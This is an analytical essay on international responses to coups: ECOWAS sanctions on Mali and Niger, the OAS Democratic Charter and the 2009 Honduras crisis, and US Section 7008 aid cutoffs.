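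The sanctions gave Goïta a popular cause. He denounced them on television as "illegal, illegitimate and inhumane" and called on Malians to protest. Huge crowds did so on 14 January, according to ISS Africa's *Beyond ECOWAS sanctions, how can Mali overcome the crisis?*. Two months into the embargo, SenePlus' *Les sanctions ouest-africaines ont suscité la colère de nombreux Maliens* reported that its economic impact was hard to measure but that people were plainly angry. Because the government had called for the protests, the turnout is weak evidence of what people privately thought. Still, the protests let Goïta appear as the country's defender, although the dispute had begun with his failure to hold elections on time.

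ECOWAS lifted the economic sanctions on 3 July 2022, after the junta published an electoral law and proposed a presidential election in February 2024. It kept Mali's suspension and the sanctions on individuals. After six months of embargo, the proposed election date was 22 months earlier than the junta's previous offer. In January, ECOWAS leaders had said they would lift the sanctions gradually, and only after satisfactory progress towards the vote. In July they accepted a promise instead, and the junta did not hold the election. The junta did repay its foreign and regional bondholders, and could soon borrow on the regional market again.

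### Niger, July 2023 to February 2024

Several of the presidents who met in Accra were in danger themselves. Two weeks later, soldiers overthrew Roch Kaboré of Burkina Faso. On 26 July 2023, Niger's presidential guard detained another of these presidents, Mohamed Bazoum, and the guard's commander, General Abdourahamane Tiani, took power.

This time ECOWAS moved much faster. ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2023) records an emergency summit in Abuja four days after the coup, chaired by Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu. The leaders gave the junta one week to restore Bazoum. If it refused, they would take all necessary measures, which "may include the use of force", according to the communiqué as reported by allAfrica.

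ECOWAS and WAEMU imposed harsher sanctions on Niger than Mali had faced. They again closed borders, stopped financial transactions and froze the government's accounts at the BCEAO. According to the World Bank's *Economic Update 2024 Niger* (2024), the trade ban also covered food, medicines and electricity, which the Mali sanctions had exempted. Nigeria, which had supplied most of Niger's electricity, cut it off. Firstpost's *Sanctions deepen economic misery in post-coup Niger* (2023) reported that by September the outages had idled factories, and food and medicine were running short.

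The one-week ultimatum expired without an intervention. On 10 August ECOWAS leaders met again and noted in a second communiqué that the junta had "defiantly repelled" all diplomatic efforts. They ordered the standby force to deploy, but it never entered Niger. Nigeria's Senate had urged Tinubu to rely on diplomacy, and the juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso had announced that they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war against them. Tiani was also holding Bazoum, and a rescue attempt would have put Bazoum's life at risk.

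The World Bank had forecast growth of 6.9 per cent for Niger in 2023 and now estimates 2.0 per cent, so income per person fell. Part of this loss came from Western donors, including the United States, which suspended aid at about the same time as ECOWAS imposed sanctions. External financing dropped by roughly 7.5 per cent of GDP. The ECOWAS sanctions and border closures delayed large-scale oil exports through a new pipeline, which were supposed to start by the end of the year. Recorded imports fell by 12 per cent and exports by 8 per cent. By 19 February 2024 the government owed regional bondholders 314 billion CFA francs ($512 million) in missed payments, about 3 per cent of GDP, and Moody's had cut its credit rating by three notches.

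Niger's junta also challenged the sanctions in court, probably encouraged by Mali's success. On 16 November 2023 the same WAEMU court refused to suspend them, which *De Bamako a Niamey* (Yougbare 2024) calls a volte-face.

Even so, the government continued to pay public salaries. It cut other spending and generated more electricity at home. Niger also has its own oil refinery and extensive informal trade, which a border closure does not easily stop.

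Inflation rose from an average of 1.2 per cent in the first half of 2023 to 6.3 per cent in the second, mainly because the crisis disrupted food imports. This is a somewhat cleaner measure than the Malian one, because the price shock from the war in Ukraine was by then more than a year old. The estimated rate of extreme poverty did not change. Higher food prices mostly hurt city dwellers, who are less likely to be poor, and farm output grew slightly faster than the population. But 13 per cent more people were short of food at the end of the year than a year earlier.

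Niger's inflation peaked after the sanctions had ended, reaching 15.5 per cent in June 2024, according to Inquirer's *Inflation forces Nigeriens to adapt what they eat*. Trade unions blamed the closed border with Benin, which has the nearest port, but by then Niger's own junta was keeping the border shut. The World Bank, which had expected high inflation that year, also pointed to the border closure, along with a poor cereal harvest. The economy still recovered, growing by 8.4 per cent in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Economy Rebounds in 2024 Thanks to Large-Scale Oil Exports*.

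ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions on Niger on 24 February 2024. The junta had not set an election date and still held Bazoum, but ECOWAS was now about to lose three members.

### The Alliance of Sahel States

The threat to invade Niger gave the three juntas a good reason to band together. In September 2023 they formed the Alliance of Sahel States (AES, from its French initials), a defence pact that also had political and economic aims. On 28 January 2024 they announced that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately, but the ECOWAS treaty requires a year's notice, so the exit took effect on 29 January 2025. In the meantime they turned the alliance into a confederation and, according to the Food Security Portal, ECOWAS eased its restrictions on all three in the hope that they would stay.

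Olugbode (2026), in *West Africa*, writes that the three juntas and ECOWAS quarrelled over military rule, sanctions and demands for elections. The juntas also complained that ECOWAS had done little to help them against jihadist insurgents and had fallen under foreign influence. Anger about past embargoes can't fully explain the exits, because Burkina Faso also left and ECOWAS had never imposed an embargo on it. But all three governments had an interest in leaving an organisation that kept asking them when they would hold elections.

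Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had made up 16 per cent of ECOWAS's population but only 7 per cent of its economy, according to allAfrica's *West Africa*, an analysis published the month after they left. They stayed in WAEMU, and so kept the CFA franc, the BCEAO and access to the regional bond market. The World Bank expected the exit to bring new tariffs and reduce trade mainly with the ECOWAS members outside WAEMU, which include Nigeria and Ghana.

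Staying in WAEMU was the sensible economic choice, but it leaves the juntas exposed to financial sanctions. The freeze that pushed Mali and Niger into default worked through the BCEAO, and the other five WAEMU governments could in principle try it again. However, they would be acting against three of the union's eight members and might drive them out of the currency as well.

Relations have since improved slowly. In July 2026 ECOWAS leaders extended their chief negotiator's mandate to December and asked members not to make separate deals with the three states, according to ActuNiger's *Cedeao-AES : les conditions des négociations se dessinent* (2026). The request suggests they feared that some coastal governments would make such deals. The two blocs held their first ministerial meeting in Dakar on 17 October and agreed to set up joint working groups on cooperation. They set no date for the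 next meeting, and nothing in their communiqué indicated that the three might rejoin. AES ministers met again in Ouagadougou in November. The Rio Times' *Sahel Ministers Review Year Two Roadmap* (2026) reports that they expressed regret over expulsions by Guinea, whose junta had kept a trade route open for Mali in 2022.

### When force was credible

Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia, who had come to power in a coup, was among the presidents who signed the 2001 protocol. In December 2016 he lost an election to Adama Barrow, conceded, and a week later changed his mind. Presidents from the region flew in to persuade him to go, while Senegal and Nigeria prepared to remove him. On 19 January 2017 Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Dakar, and ECOWAS troops crossed the border the same day. They then halted to allow a last round of talks. The Gambian army chief had said his men would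 not fight, and on 21 January Jammeh flew into exile.

The Gambia is a rare case of successful compellence, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Senegal surrounds the country on every side except the coast, and the Gambian army was tiny. The president-elect was free and could invite the troops in. The UN Security Council had also endorsed ECOWAS's efforts, though without explicitly authorising force.

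President Talon of Benin was likewise free to ask for help during the failed coup of 7 December 2025. Nigeria sent ground troops as well as the aircraft that bombed the mutineers, and ECOWAS ordered in soldiers from Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone. The attempt might have failed without foreign help, since loyal units had kept control of the key sites. But the intervention came while the outcome was still open, so foreign force could still reduce the plotters' chance of success. In Niger, ECOWAS threatened to intervene after the army command had sided with the coup, and intervening would have meant war with the whole army, and perhaps with Mali and Burkina Faso.

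Eleven days before the coup attempt in Benin, officers seized power in Guinea-Bissau, and ECOWAS did not use the small stabilisation force it already had there against them. The Benin case therefore does not show that ECOWAS now reverses coups by force as a rule.

### Why the sanctions failed in the Sahel

Critics objected from the beginning that the sanctions hurt the wrong people. Within days of the Abuja summit, FIDH's *Niger* (2023), a statement by an international federation of human rights groups, warned that civilians were already the main victims of the coup and would suffer more. The food shortages in Niger support this objection, and the crowds in Bamako suggest that hardship can help a junta politically. But the objection does not easily explain why the sanctions failed, because Mali's junta conceded more under the embargo than it did after the mildest measures. The travel bans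 and personal asset freezes of November 2021 were followed by an offer to hold the election almost five years late. The junta cut that delay by a year just before the Accra summit, and by another 22 months under the embargo.

Dersso and Shewadeg take nearly the opposite view, partly blaming lax enforcement for the persistence of coups. Their main evidence is that coup leaders elsewhere have won elections and then recognition, which is a different problem from the one in the Sahel. The sanctions on Mali and Niger were strong enough to push both governments into default, but ECOWAS lifted them on weak terms, accepting a promise from Mali and getting nothing from Niger.

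That weakness also made the next threat harder to believe. ECOWAS had activated its standby force over Mali in January 2022 but had not used it, so Tiani had some reason to doubt the ultimatum. He could also expect the embargo to hurt the countries enforcing it. *Niger's coup*, an analysis by the European policy institute ECDPM, described truckloads of produce stuck at the Nigerian border and predicted that the neighbours' need to trade might undo the sanctions before the officers gave in. Credendo noted that ECOWAS members had already been very divided over Mali.

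Mali's junta had the most ways around the sanctions. It could export gold by air, truck goods through Guinea and Mauritania, spend deposits it had moved before the sanctions, and rely on Russian fighters for some of its security. Niger's junta had fewer options because it could not quickly replace Nigeria's electricity or get its oil to the coast, and the country's growth collapsed. Yet it conceded nothing, while Mali's junta offered a new election date. If the ability to evade sanctions were the main explanation for how juntas responded, Mali's should have conceded less than Niger's.

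The difference probably lies in what ECOWAS asked for. Mali's officers had to name an earlier election date, and they gave up little by doing so because they could postpone the election again, as they did. Tiani had to return power to the president he had detained, and he could expect prison if he complied. No plausible loss of trade or credit outweighs that for the person deciding. An invasion might have, but he had good reason to think ECOWAS would not invade.

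## The Inter-American Democratic Charter and the 2009 Honduras coup

The Organization of American States (OAS) includes nearly every country in the Western Hemisphere. In practice, the most it does to a coup government is take away its seat, and it has no equivalent of ECOWAS's embargoes and bank freezes. But the United States is a member, and the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Inter-American Development Bank are all based in Washington, like the OAS. When the Honduran army deposed President Manuel Zelaya in 2009, the OAS suspended the country, and lenders and donors withheld hundreds of millions of dollars. The people who removed Zelaya still kept him out of office until his term ended.

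### From Resolution 1080 to the Democratic Charter

In June 1991 the OAS General Assembly adopted Resolution 1080 in Santiago. It obliged the secretary general to call an immediate meeting after any "sudden or irregular interruption" of democratic government, but it prescribed no penalty. The Washington Protocol, signed in 1992 and in force from 1997, added one by amending the organisation's founding treaty to let the General Assembly suspend a member whose democratically constituted government "has been overthrown by force".

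That wording does not cover a self-coup like the one in Peru in 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress with the army's help. After Fujimori fell in 2000, Peru's new government proposed a broader text, which the General Assembly adopted in Lima on 11 September 2001. That text, the OAS's *Inter-American Democratic Charter* (2001), covers both an "unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order" and an "unconstitutional alteration of the constitutional regime" that seriously impairs that order. Its enforcement rules are in six articles.

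| Article | Who can act | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | A government that considers itself at risk | It may ask the OAS for help |
| 18 | The secretary general or the Permanent Council, with that government's prior consent | Visits, a report and a collective assessment |
| 19 | No trigger specified | An interruption or serious alteration bars the government from OAS meetings while it lasts |
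| 20 | Any member state or the secretary general | An emergency meeting of the Permanent Council, then diplomacy, then a special session of the General Assembly |
| 21 | Two thirds of the member states | Suspension, once diplomacy has failed |
| 22 | Any member state or the secretary general may propose it; two thirds of the member states must agree | Readmission |

The Permanent Council consists of the members' ambassadors. Suspension needs the votes of two thirds of all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A suspended state keeps its obligations, especially on human rights. The Charter does not mention loans, trade or visas. Unlike the African Union's rules, it does not ban coup leaders from later elections. It also gives them no deadline for restoring constitutional order.

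### Was Zelaya's removal constitutional?

Zelaya was due to leave office on 27 January 2010, and the constitution barred him from a second term. In March 2009 he called a referendum for 28 June on whether the November general election should include an extra ballot box, the "fourth urn", for a vote on convening an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents suspected that he wanted to stay in power, which he denied. When a court suspended the referendum, he recast it as a non-binding poll, and the courts ruled that illegal too. On 24 June he dismissed the armed forces chief for refusing to help with the logistics, and the next day he led supporters to an air force base to collect the ballot papers.

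His government also asked the OAS for support that week, according to the Carter Center, a kind of request that Article 17 allows. The OAS passed a supportive resolution on 26 June. Two days later, just before the polls opened, soldiers arrested Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress replaced him that afternoon with its own president, Roberto Micheletti, who was next in line because the vice-president had resigned.

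Micheletti called this a constitutional succession. The Supreme Court had issued an arrest warrant, civilians still ran every branch of government, and Congress had reportedly approved the change with 122 of its 128 votes. The best legal argument for his side appeared that August in the Law Library of Congress' *Constitutional Law Issues*. Honduras had repealed its impeachment clause in 2003, so no article expressly allowed Congress to remove a president. But Congress could "disapprove" of the executive's conduct and could interpret the constitution by a two-thirds vote. The Law Library concluded that Congress had implicitly interpreted "disapprove" to include removal. It also found that flying Zelaya abroad violated Article 102, which forbids expatriating any Honduran.

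The American law professor Doug Cassel (2009), in *Honduras*, answered that only the Supreme Court could try a president, and that Congress had deposed Zelaya without a hearing. Congress had accepted a resignation letter that Zelaya immediately called a forgery, but its decree did not mention the letter. The only relevant power the decree cited was the power to replace an absent president, and Zelaya was absent only because the army had flown him out of the country. Defenders of the removal later cited Article 239, under which an official who proposes to allow presidential re-election "immediately" loses his post. Cassel objected that the article did not say who decides whether an official has done this, and that Congress had not relied on it.

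Cassel has the stronger argument. The clause about disapproval also covers the judiciary, the electoral tribunal and the chief prosecutor, so on the Law Library's reading Congress could dismiss any of them too. The American ambassador largely agreed with Cassel in a confidential cable, U.S. Embassy in Tegucigalpa's *Open and Shut*, calling the removal an illegal coup while accepting that Zelaya may have broken the law. BBC's *Honduras Truth Commission rules Zelaya removal was coup* reports that two years later Honduras's truth commission also judged the removal a coup. The commission held both sides responsible, found that Congress had exceeded its powers, and attributed 20 deaths to the repression that followed.

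The dispute also mattered for the OAS's powers. Cassel points out that Honduras was a debatable case under the older test of overthrow by force, because Congress had formally replaced Zelaya by a peaceful vote. The test under the Democratic Charter is instead whether the change was unconstitutional, which requires foreign governments to interpret another country's constitution.

### Seven months of isolation

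The OAS gave Micheletti three days to reinstate Zelaya, and on 4 July it suspended Honduras by 33 votes to none, its first suspension since Cuba's in 1962. The resolution only encouraged members to review their relations with Honduras, although Venezuela and Brazil had wanted something mandatory, according to Mail & Guardian's *OAS suspends Honduras over coup against Zelaya* (2009).

The Congressional Research Service's *Honduran Political Crisis, June 2009-January 2010* records that international lenders withheld about $485 million from Honduras after the coup, and the European Union withheld $93 million. Neighbouring countries closed their borders to trade for 48 hours, and Venezuela, which had supplied half of Honduras's oil imports, stopped deliveries. No country recognised Micheletti's government.

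The United States suspended some aid in July and terminated it in September. The Congressional Research Service puts the loss at $32.7 million. GAO's *Review of U.S. Response to the Honduran Political Crisis of 2009* (2011), an audit for Congress, gives a figure of almost $36 million, including some money from earlier years. The State Department never formally declared a "military coup", which would have made the cuts compulsory, but it used the same legal test to choose which programmes to end. Another $42.5 million, mostly for areas such as education and disease prevention, still reached Honduras that year. Washington also revoked the visas of Micheletti's officials and supporters in four rounds between July 2009 and January 2010, and its embassy stopped issuing ordinary business and tourist visas.

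Lenders and donors withheld a little over $610 million in total, or roughly 4 per cent of Honduras's annual output, though some of the loans may have been due to be paid out in later years.

Costa Rica's president, Óscar Arias, began mediating on 9 July. His San José Accord would have returned Zelaya to office at the head of a unity government, with an amnesty for both sides. Zelaya accepted it, but Micheletti's side did not. A delegation of foreign ministers tried again in August and failed. On 3 September the United States said that, as things stood, it could not support the outcome of the November election. This was probably its most serious threat, because carrying it out would have extended the isolation to Micheletti's successor.

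Zelaya secretly returned to Honduras and took refuge in the Brazilian embassy on 21 September. Micheletti responded by suspending civil liberties and shutting two opposition broadcasters. On 30 October, with senior American officials in Tegucigalpa, the two men signed a deal. It provided for a unity government by 5 November and foreign recognition of the election, but it left Zelaya's reinstatement to a vote in Congress with no set date.

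The deal collapsed within a week. Micheletti named a unity government headed by himself. The United States announced that it would support the election whatever happened to the accord, so the Honduran Congress had little reason left to hurry. It scheduled its vote on reinstating Zelaya for 2 December, three days after the election, and 111 of its 128 members voted against him.

Micheletti inherited an electoral timetable and an electoral tribunal that predated the coup, and the parties had already chosen their candidates in primaries in November 2008. Porfirio Lobo of the opposition National Party won on 29 November 2009 with 56.6 per cent. Turnout was just under 50 per cent, some candidates withdrew in protest, and the OAS, the EU and the Carter Center cancelled their observer missions. The United States and several other countries in the region accepted Lobo, while Brazil and others refused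 because Zelaya had never returned to office. American aid resumed in March 2010.

Honduras got its OAS seat back on 1 June 2011, more than 16 months after Micheletti had left office. By then, Colombia and Venezuela had brokered an agreement between Lobo and Zelaya, a court had dropped the corruption charges against Zelaya, and he had come home four days earlier. The vote was 32 to 1 (Giraldi 2011, *Brazil votes to allow Honduras to return to OAS*). Ecuador voted against because nobody had punished those who deposed Zelaya, according to the BBC's *OAS lifts Honduras suspension after Zelaya agreement*.

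### What other plotters could learn from it

The coup's leaders arguably won by holding out. After seizing Zelaya, they had to last 154 days until the election and 213 until the inauguration. Each month of talks also reduced what the other side could gain, and when Zelaya signed the October deal, he had less than three months of his term left. Cassel had warned two weeks earlier that the coup would become "a menacing precedent" for the hemisphere if it was allowed to stand.

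The coup's leaders also benefited personally. Congress made Micheletti a deputy for life and gave him and some 50 others permanent security. A judge dismissed the charges against the military commanders for exiling Zelaya, and on Lobo's first day in office a political amnesty covered those involved in the coup.

On the other reading, isolation was expensive and the coup's leaders did not keep power. Micheletti had to cut spending by 10 per cent in central government and 20 per cent in decentralised state bodies. The economy shrank by an estimated 4.4 per cent in 2009, although the US recession was already reducing exports and remittances. Some Honduran officials told GAO that the US government had pressed Micheletti to step down before the inauguration. He announced a leave of absence six days before the inauguration but, according to the Congressional Research Service, continued to exercise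 the president's powers.

The costs are well documented, but it is much less clear that they forced Micheletti from office. Congress had appointed him only for the rest of Zelaya's term, and when he took office he promised to hold the November election on schedule. Foreign pressure may have made it harder for him to break that promise, but there is little sign that he wanted to.

The plotters wanted to remove Zelaya, and withholding loans from his successor could not undo that. They had achieved their aim once he was flown out of the country, and the election calendar limited how long they would face penalties. Honduras is therefore an encouraging example for people who want to remove a particular president and have an election coming up, but much less so for an officer who hopes to rule for ten years.

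### Venezuela in 2002 and Paraguay in 2012

The first test of the Democratic Charter came seven months after its adoption. On 12 April 2002 Venezuelan officers removed President Hugo Chávez and installed Pedro Carmona, the head of the main business federation, who dissolved the National Assembly and the Supreme Court by decree. The Permanent Council condemned the takeover the next day under Article 20 and called a special session of the General Assembly. Before it could meet, loyal troops and large crowds restored Chávez, within about two days of his removal. The coup had also lost some of its own supporters because of Carmona's decree. The United States had at first blamed Chávez for his own fall, so the plotters had some reason to hope it would accept the new government.

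Paraguay's Congress removed President Fernando Lugo on 22 June 2012, a week after a clash over occupied land killed 17 people. The constitution expressly allowed impeachment for poor performance, and the army took no part. But the process took little more than a day, and Lugo's lawyers had about two hours to defend him. The trade bloc Mercosur suspended Paraguay until after its next election, without economic sanctions. The OAS sent a mission led by its secretary general, who advised against suspension. Here too, an election was already scheduled, for April 2013, and Lugo's replacement served until the winner took office.

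Unlike Honduras's Congress, Paraguay's had a clear legal power to remove the president, and it used no soldiers. The two organisations in effect disagreed about whether such a short trial counts as due process.

### Elected leaders who dismantle checks from within

The Charter has done much less against presidents who weaken courts, legislatures and elections while in office. This is partly because, under Articles 17 and 18, only a "government", in practice the executive, can ask for help, and the OAS needs that government's consent to send a mission. A court or congress under attack from the president has no equivalent right. This worked badly in Peru, where President Pedro Castillo, facing removal by Congress, appealed to the Charter in October 2022 and the OAS sent a delegation. On 7 December he tried to dissolve Congress, which removed him the same day.

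Article 20 does not require the government's consent, but someone must show that a change was unconstitutional. As in Africa, a friendly court can rule that it was not. In 2015, for example, the Honduran Supreme Court struck down the ban on re-election that Zelaya's opponents had claimed to be defending. President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later in a disputed count. The OAS secretary general called for a new election, but the organisation did not suspend Honduras. Article 21 is also difficult to apply to gradual erosion, because it provides for suspension after an "interruption" of the democratic order and does not repeat the word "alteration", which better describes such erosion.

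Suspending a member requires a two-thirds vote, and OAS governments, like the African Union's heads of state, unite more easily against coups than against the erosion of democracy by a fellow incumbent. Perina (2013), a former OAS official, observed that the commitment to protect representative democracy appeared to be declining in many Latin American states. In June 2018 a resolution that opened the way to suspending Venezuela passed with 19 votes and 11 abstentions, several votes short of what suspension itself would have required.

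Venezuela had already given notice that it was leaving the OAS, and Nicaragua did the same in 2021. By 2026 the Charter's supporters were worried about democratic erosion. Panama, which hosted the OAS General Assembly that June, pressed members to act on it (Newsroom Panama, *Panama Calls on the OAS to Take Action Against the Democratic Decline*, 2026). Ratzlaff's article for the Charter's 25th anniversary, *25 años defendiendo la democracia* (2026), also identified containing this erosion as the Charter's challenge.

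In July 2026 Nicaragua's co-president, Daniel Ortega, suggested that his opponents would get no more elections, and his government proposed barring "traitors to the homeland" from running. On 19 August the OAS Permanent Council declared that representative democracy "no longer exists" in Nicaragua and called an urgent meeting of foreign ministers. Dominican Republic Post's *International body votes to convene emergency meeting over Nicaragua* (2026) gives the vote as 29 to 1, far more than the two thirds that suspension requires. But Nicaragua had completed its withdrawal from the OAS in 2023 and could not be suspended, so the council had to act under the articles on emergency meetings in the organization's founding treaty.

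## United States aid cutoffs after coups

Each year, Congress includes a clause in the act that funds foreign aid, usually numbered Section 7008, that prohibits most direct American aid to a new government if soldiers have deposed an elected leader. Unlike a suspension by the African Union or the OAS, this cutoff needs no vote among governments. But the State Department, which administers the aid, also decides whether such a coup has happened. In 2009, the United States followed the clause by ending some of its aid to Honduras, but did not concede that the clause applied.

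### What the clause stops

The first version of the aid cutoff, passed in 1984, covered only El Salvador. Harrison (2022), in *The Complexities of Calling a Coup a Coup*, explains that the country was in a civil war that had followed a 1979 coup, and that Congress and the administration disagreed about how much aid to send. Congress required the aid to stop if the army deposed the president. A year later, it extended the rule to every country that received aid under the act.

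The clause now applies when the military deposes a "duly elected head of government" or plays "a decisive role" in a coup that does so. Congress added the second condition for fiscal year 2012. State Department lawyers had argued that the coup in Honduras was not strictly "military" because the country's courts and legislature took part.

The ban covers economic aid, security aid, multilateral assistance, and export and investment support, but only where the money goes directly to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) lists many exceptions. Programmes run by charities or contractors can often continue, and so can humanitarian relief, help with elections, and some spending on health, education and counternarcotics. Mali received $73 million in humanitarian aid in fiscal year 2022 while the ban was in force.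 In practice the clause mainly stops military aid. The clause doesn't mention the Pentagon's separate budget, but the Pentagon's main programme for training and equipping foreign forces may not provide help that another law prohibits. American troops already in the country can stay.

Full aid can resume only when the secretary of state certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office. Setting an election date or appointing a civilian prime minister is not enough. Sudan has been under the ban since its 1989 coup. In December 2022 Congress loosened the rule by allowing aid that supports a transition to democracy and letting the secretary waive the ban for individual programmes on national security grounds. By mid-2026 the State Department had used the waiver once, in 2024, for maritime security aid to Gabon.

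The number and wording of Section 7008 have not changed for 2026. Congress's *H.R. 7006* (2026), the text agreed by House and Senate negotiators, contains both the ban and the waiver. The foreign aid act became law on 3 February as part of a larger package, according to the ONE Campaign's *Summary of FY26 NSRP Appropriations Congressional Requirements*. A stopgap law extends the funding to 11 December 2026, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, expects Congress to pass another stopgap. The House's bill for the following year, *H.R. 8595*, also keeps Section 7008.

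### No duty to decide

Section 7008 sets no deadline for the State Department to decide whether a coup took place, and it gives no one outside the executive branch a formal role in the decision. Harrison (2023), in *Impacts of Section 7008, the 'Coup Restriction', on U.S. Policy in Niger*, points out that the ban legally begins as soon as soldiers depose an elected leader, whatever American officials call it. In practice, aid can continue until those officials acknowledge that the law applies.

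American administrations have found several ways to avoid triggering the legal ban on aid after coups. After the 2010 coup in Niger, the State Department suggested that President Tandja was no longer duly elected because he had extended his own rule. American officials called the fall of Burkina Faso's president in 2014 a "popular uprising", although military commanders had pressed him to go. The United States still suspended aid to Niger in 2010, as it had in Honduras, but it could restart programmes when it liked because it had not invoked the ban.

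None of these arguments worked well for Egypt. Mohamed Morsi had won the presidency in 2012. In July 2013, amid mass protests, the army under General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi removed him, suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. *U.S. Foreign Aid and Morsi's Ouster* (Jahangiri and Aziz, 2013) reports that Egypt received $1.5 billion a year in American aid, second only to Israel, and that about $1.3 billion of it was military. The aid was tied to Egypt's peace treaty with Israel, and American arms makers such as Lockheed Martin also earned money from it.

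The Obama administration decided not to determine whether a coup had occurred. The State Department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, told reporters that the law "does not require us to make a formal determination", according to a transcript published by Lawfare. At a White House briefing, the president's spokesman cited the national interest as the reason for not choosing a label. Several senators, including John McCain, wanted to suspend the aid.

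In a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, one of the sharpest critics of this decision agreed that the clause was too rigid, but argued that the president should have asked Congress for a waiver instead of ignoring the law. This seems right, because if the ban takes effect only when the government chooses to examine the facts, the government can avoid the ban by choosing not to examine them.

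The United States did impose a smaller penalty on Egypt. In October 2013 the administration held back fighter jets and some other large weapons, but it released the jets in March 2015. From fiscal year 2014 onwards, Congress allowed aid to Egypt, with conditions, despite the coup clause.

The United States had less money at stake in Niger but more of its own people there. About 1,100 American troops were in the country when Tiani overthrew Bazoum in July 2023. They trained Nigerien forces and flew surveillance aircraft from Niamey and from Agadez, where the United States had spent more than $100 million on a drone base. Between 2012 and 2021, the United States had given Niger over $500 million in military equipment and training.

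The United States reacted within days but did not yet call the events a coup. In early August, Blinken's (2023) *Foreign Assistance Programs and Events in Niger* announced an "interim" pause in some aid, which came to nearly $200 million, and the Pentagon stopped working with Niger's army. Victoria Nuland, a senior American diplomat, flew to Niamey but failed to persuade General Moussa Salaou Barmou, whom the United States had trained, to support a settlement. He later told the *Wall Street Journal* that if sovereignty meant losing American aid, "then let it be."

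The State Department announced its finding on 10 October, 76 days after the coup. Officials said they had exhausted every other option, including urging the junta to restore civilian rule within four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. declares ouster of Niger's president a coup, suspends military aid* (2023). The earlier pause in aid became a suspension. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American agency that funds large development projects, also halted work on a $302 million transport programme, according to the State Department's statement on allAfrica. A CNN report carried by ABC 17 News put the agency's total affected aid at $442 million.

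The legal case for a coup finding was about equally clear in Egypt in 2013 and Niger in 2023, since in both the army had removed an elected president. But in 2013 a finding would have cut off one of America's largest aid programmes, and the administration had no power to waive the cutoff. By 2023 the law allowed a waiver, and the administration had already paused much of the aid to Niger.

The American bases stayed open after the finding, but in March 2024 Niger's junta ended the agreement that allowed American troops in the country, and the last of them left that September. By then the two governments were also quarrelling over the junta's ties with Russia, so it's hard to say how much the aid cutoff contributed to the junta's decision.

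### Other decisions

The table gives the time from each coup to the American decision. The sums are not strictly comparable, because some cover only security aid.

| Coup | US decision | Time taken | Aid affected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, March 2012 | Clause applied | About three weeks | At least $13 million | Aid resumed after the 2013 election |
| Thailand, May 2014 | Clause applied | First suspension the next day | About $4.7 million in security aid | Ban lifted after the 2019 election |
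| Myanmar, February 2021 | Clause applied | One day | About $42 million moved away from government programmes | Ban still in force in July 2026 |
| Chad, April 2021 | No coup finding | None made | None under the clause | Aid remained legal |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | Clause applied | 25 days | About $160 million | Ban still in force in July 2026 |
| Gabon, August 2023 | Clause applied | 54 days | No total announced | Waiver in 2024; ban lifted after the 2025 election |

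Thailand was a treaty ally, but the United States acted quickly there, perhaps because it had only a few million dollars of aid to suspend. It took longer over Burkina Faso and Niger, where it had counter-terrorism programmes to lose. This suggests that the value of the aid relationship matters more than the country's general importance. Gabon fits this pattern less well, since it received little American aid but the United States still took 54 days to act. The reason may be that the deposed president, Ali Bongo, had just been declared the winner of a disputed election, so officials could reasonably argue about whether he was duly elected.

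The ban can end while coup leaders remain in politics. The heads of the juntas in Thailand and Gabon led the governments that took office after the elections.

### The case for discretion

American officials usually want something from a new junta, such as continued use of a base, intelligence, or the release of the deposed president. They can offer aid in return, but a coup finding rules most of it out. The Council on Foreign Relations says that an early finding may also make a coup that could still fail look as if it has succeeded. Officials also worry that others will take America's place. When the Biden administration considered giving nonlethal aid to Burkina Faso's army, a Pentagon official told the *Washington Post* that if America didn't help, "someone else will", and named China and the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

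Critics worry more about the next group of plotters. Harrison warns that avoiding the word "coup" damages American credibility and could weaken Section 7008 as a deterrent. An officer in a country with an important American base can look at Egypt and conclude that Washington will find a way around its own law. In the earlier model of a plotter's decision, that conclusion lowers q, the chance of punishment, mainly in the countries that receive the most American aid, where the cost c would otherwise be highest.

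The record only weakly supports the argument about leverage. In Niger, the United States went 76 days without making a finding, but the junta neither freed Bazoum nor set an election date. In Burkina Faso, the United States waited 25 days and kept some programmes going, hoping to secure a transition timetable. Eight months after the first coup, Captain Ibrahim Traoré carried out another and then repeatedly delayed elections. Even the Council on Foreign Relations, which favours bargaining with juntas that have consolidated power, admits that offering aid in stages has had mixed results with recent coups.

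The argument about timing is better, since declaring a president overthrown serves little purpose while he still has a real chance of returning. But it justifies a delay of days or perhaps weeks, not a refusal to decide at all, as in Egypt. The waiver has also weakened the case for avoiding a decision, because the State Department can now declare a coup and still keep a programme it considers vital. Some congressional staff told Harrison that this was part of the waiver's purpose.

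The critics' argument is also incomplete, because they have not shown that plotters follow these decisions closely. Barmou's answer suggests that some officers would accept losing aid even if they were certain it would happen.

### After the aid cuts of 2025

The threat to cut off aid deters plotters only if they expect to receive aid otherwise. In January 2025 President Donald Trump froze most foreign aid for a review. His administration then cancelled more than four-fifths of the programmes of USAID, the main American development agency, and closed the agency that July. Where these cuts ended support for clinics and farm projects, the United States can no longer threaten to withdraw that support after a coup.

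The cuts affected Section 7008 less than this suggests. Charities and contractors ran many of the cancelled programmes, so the clause would often not have stopped them anyway. Military aid largely survived. USGLC, an American coalition that supports foreign aid, reports that Congress provided $8.9 billion for international security assistance in fiscal year 2026, 1 per cent more than the year before and $2.7 billion more than the administration had requested. But Israel and Egypt have long received most of the largest component, grants for buying American weapons. Armies in much of coup-prone Africa received far less of this money, so the development cuts removed much of what Washington could threaten to withhold.

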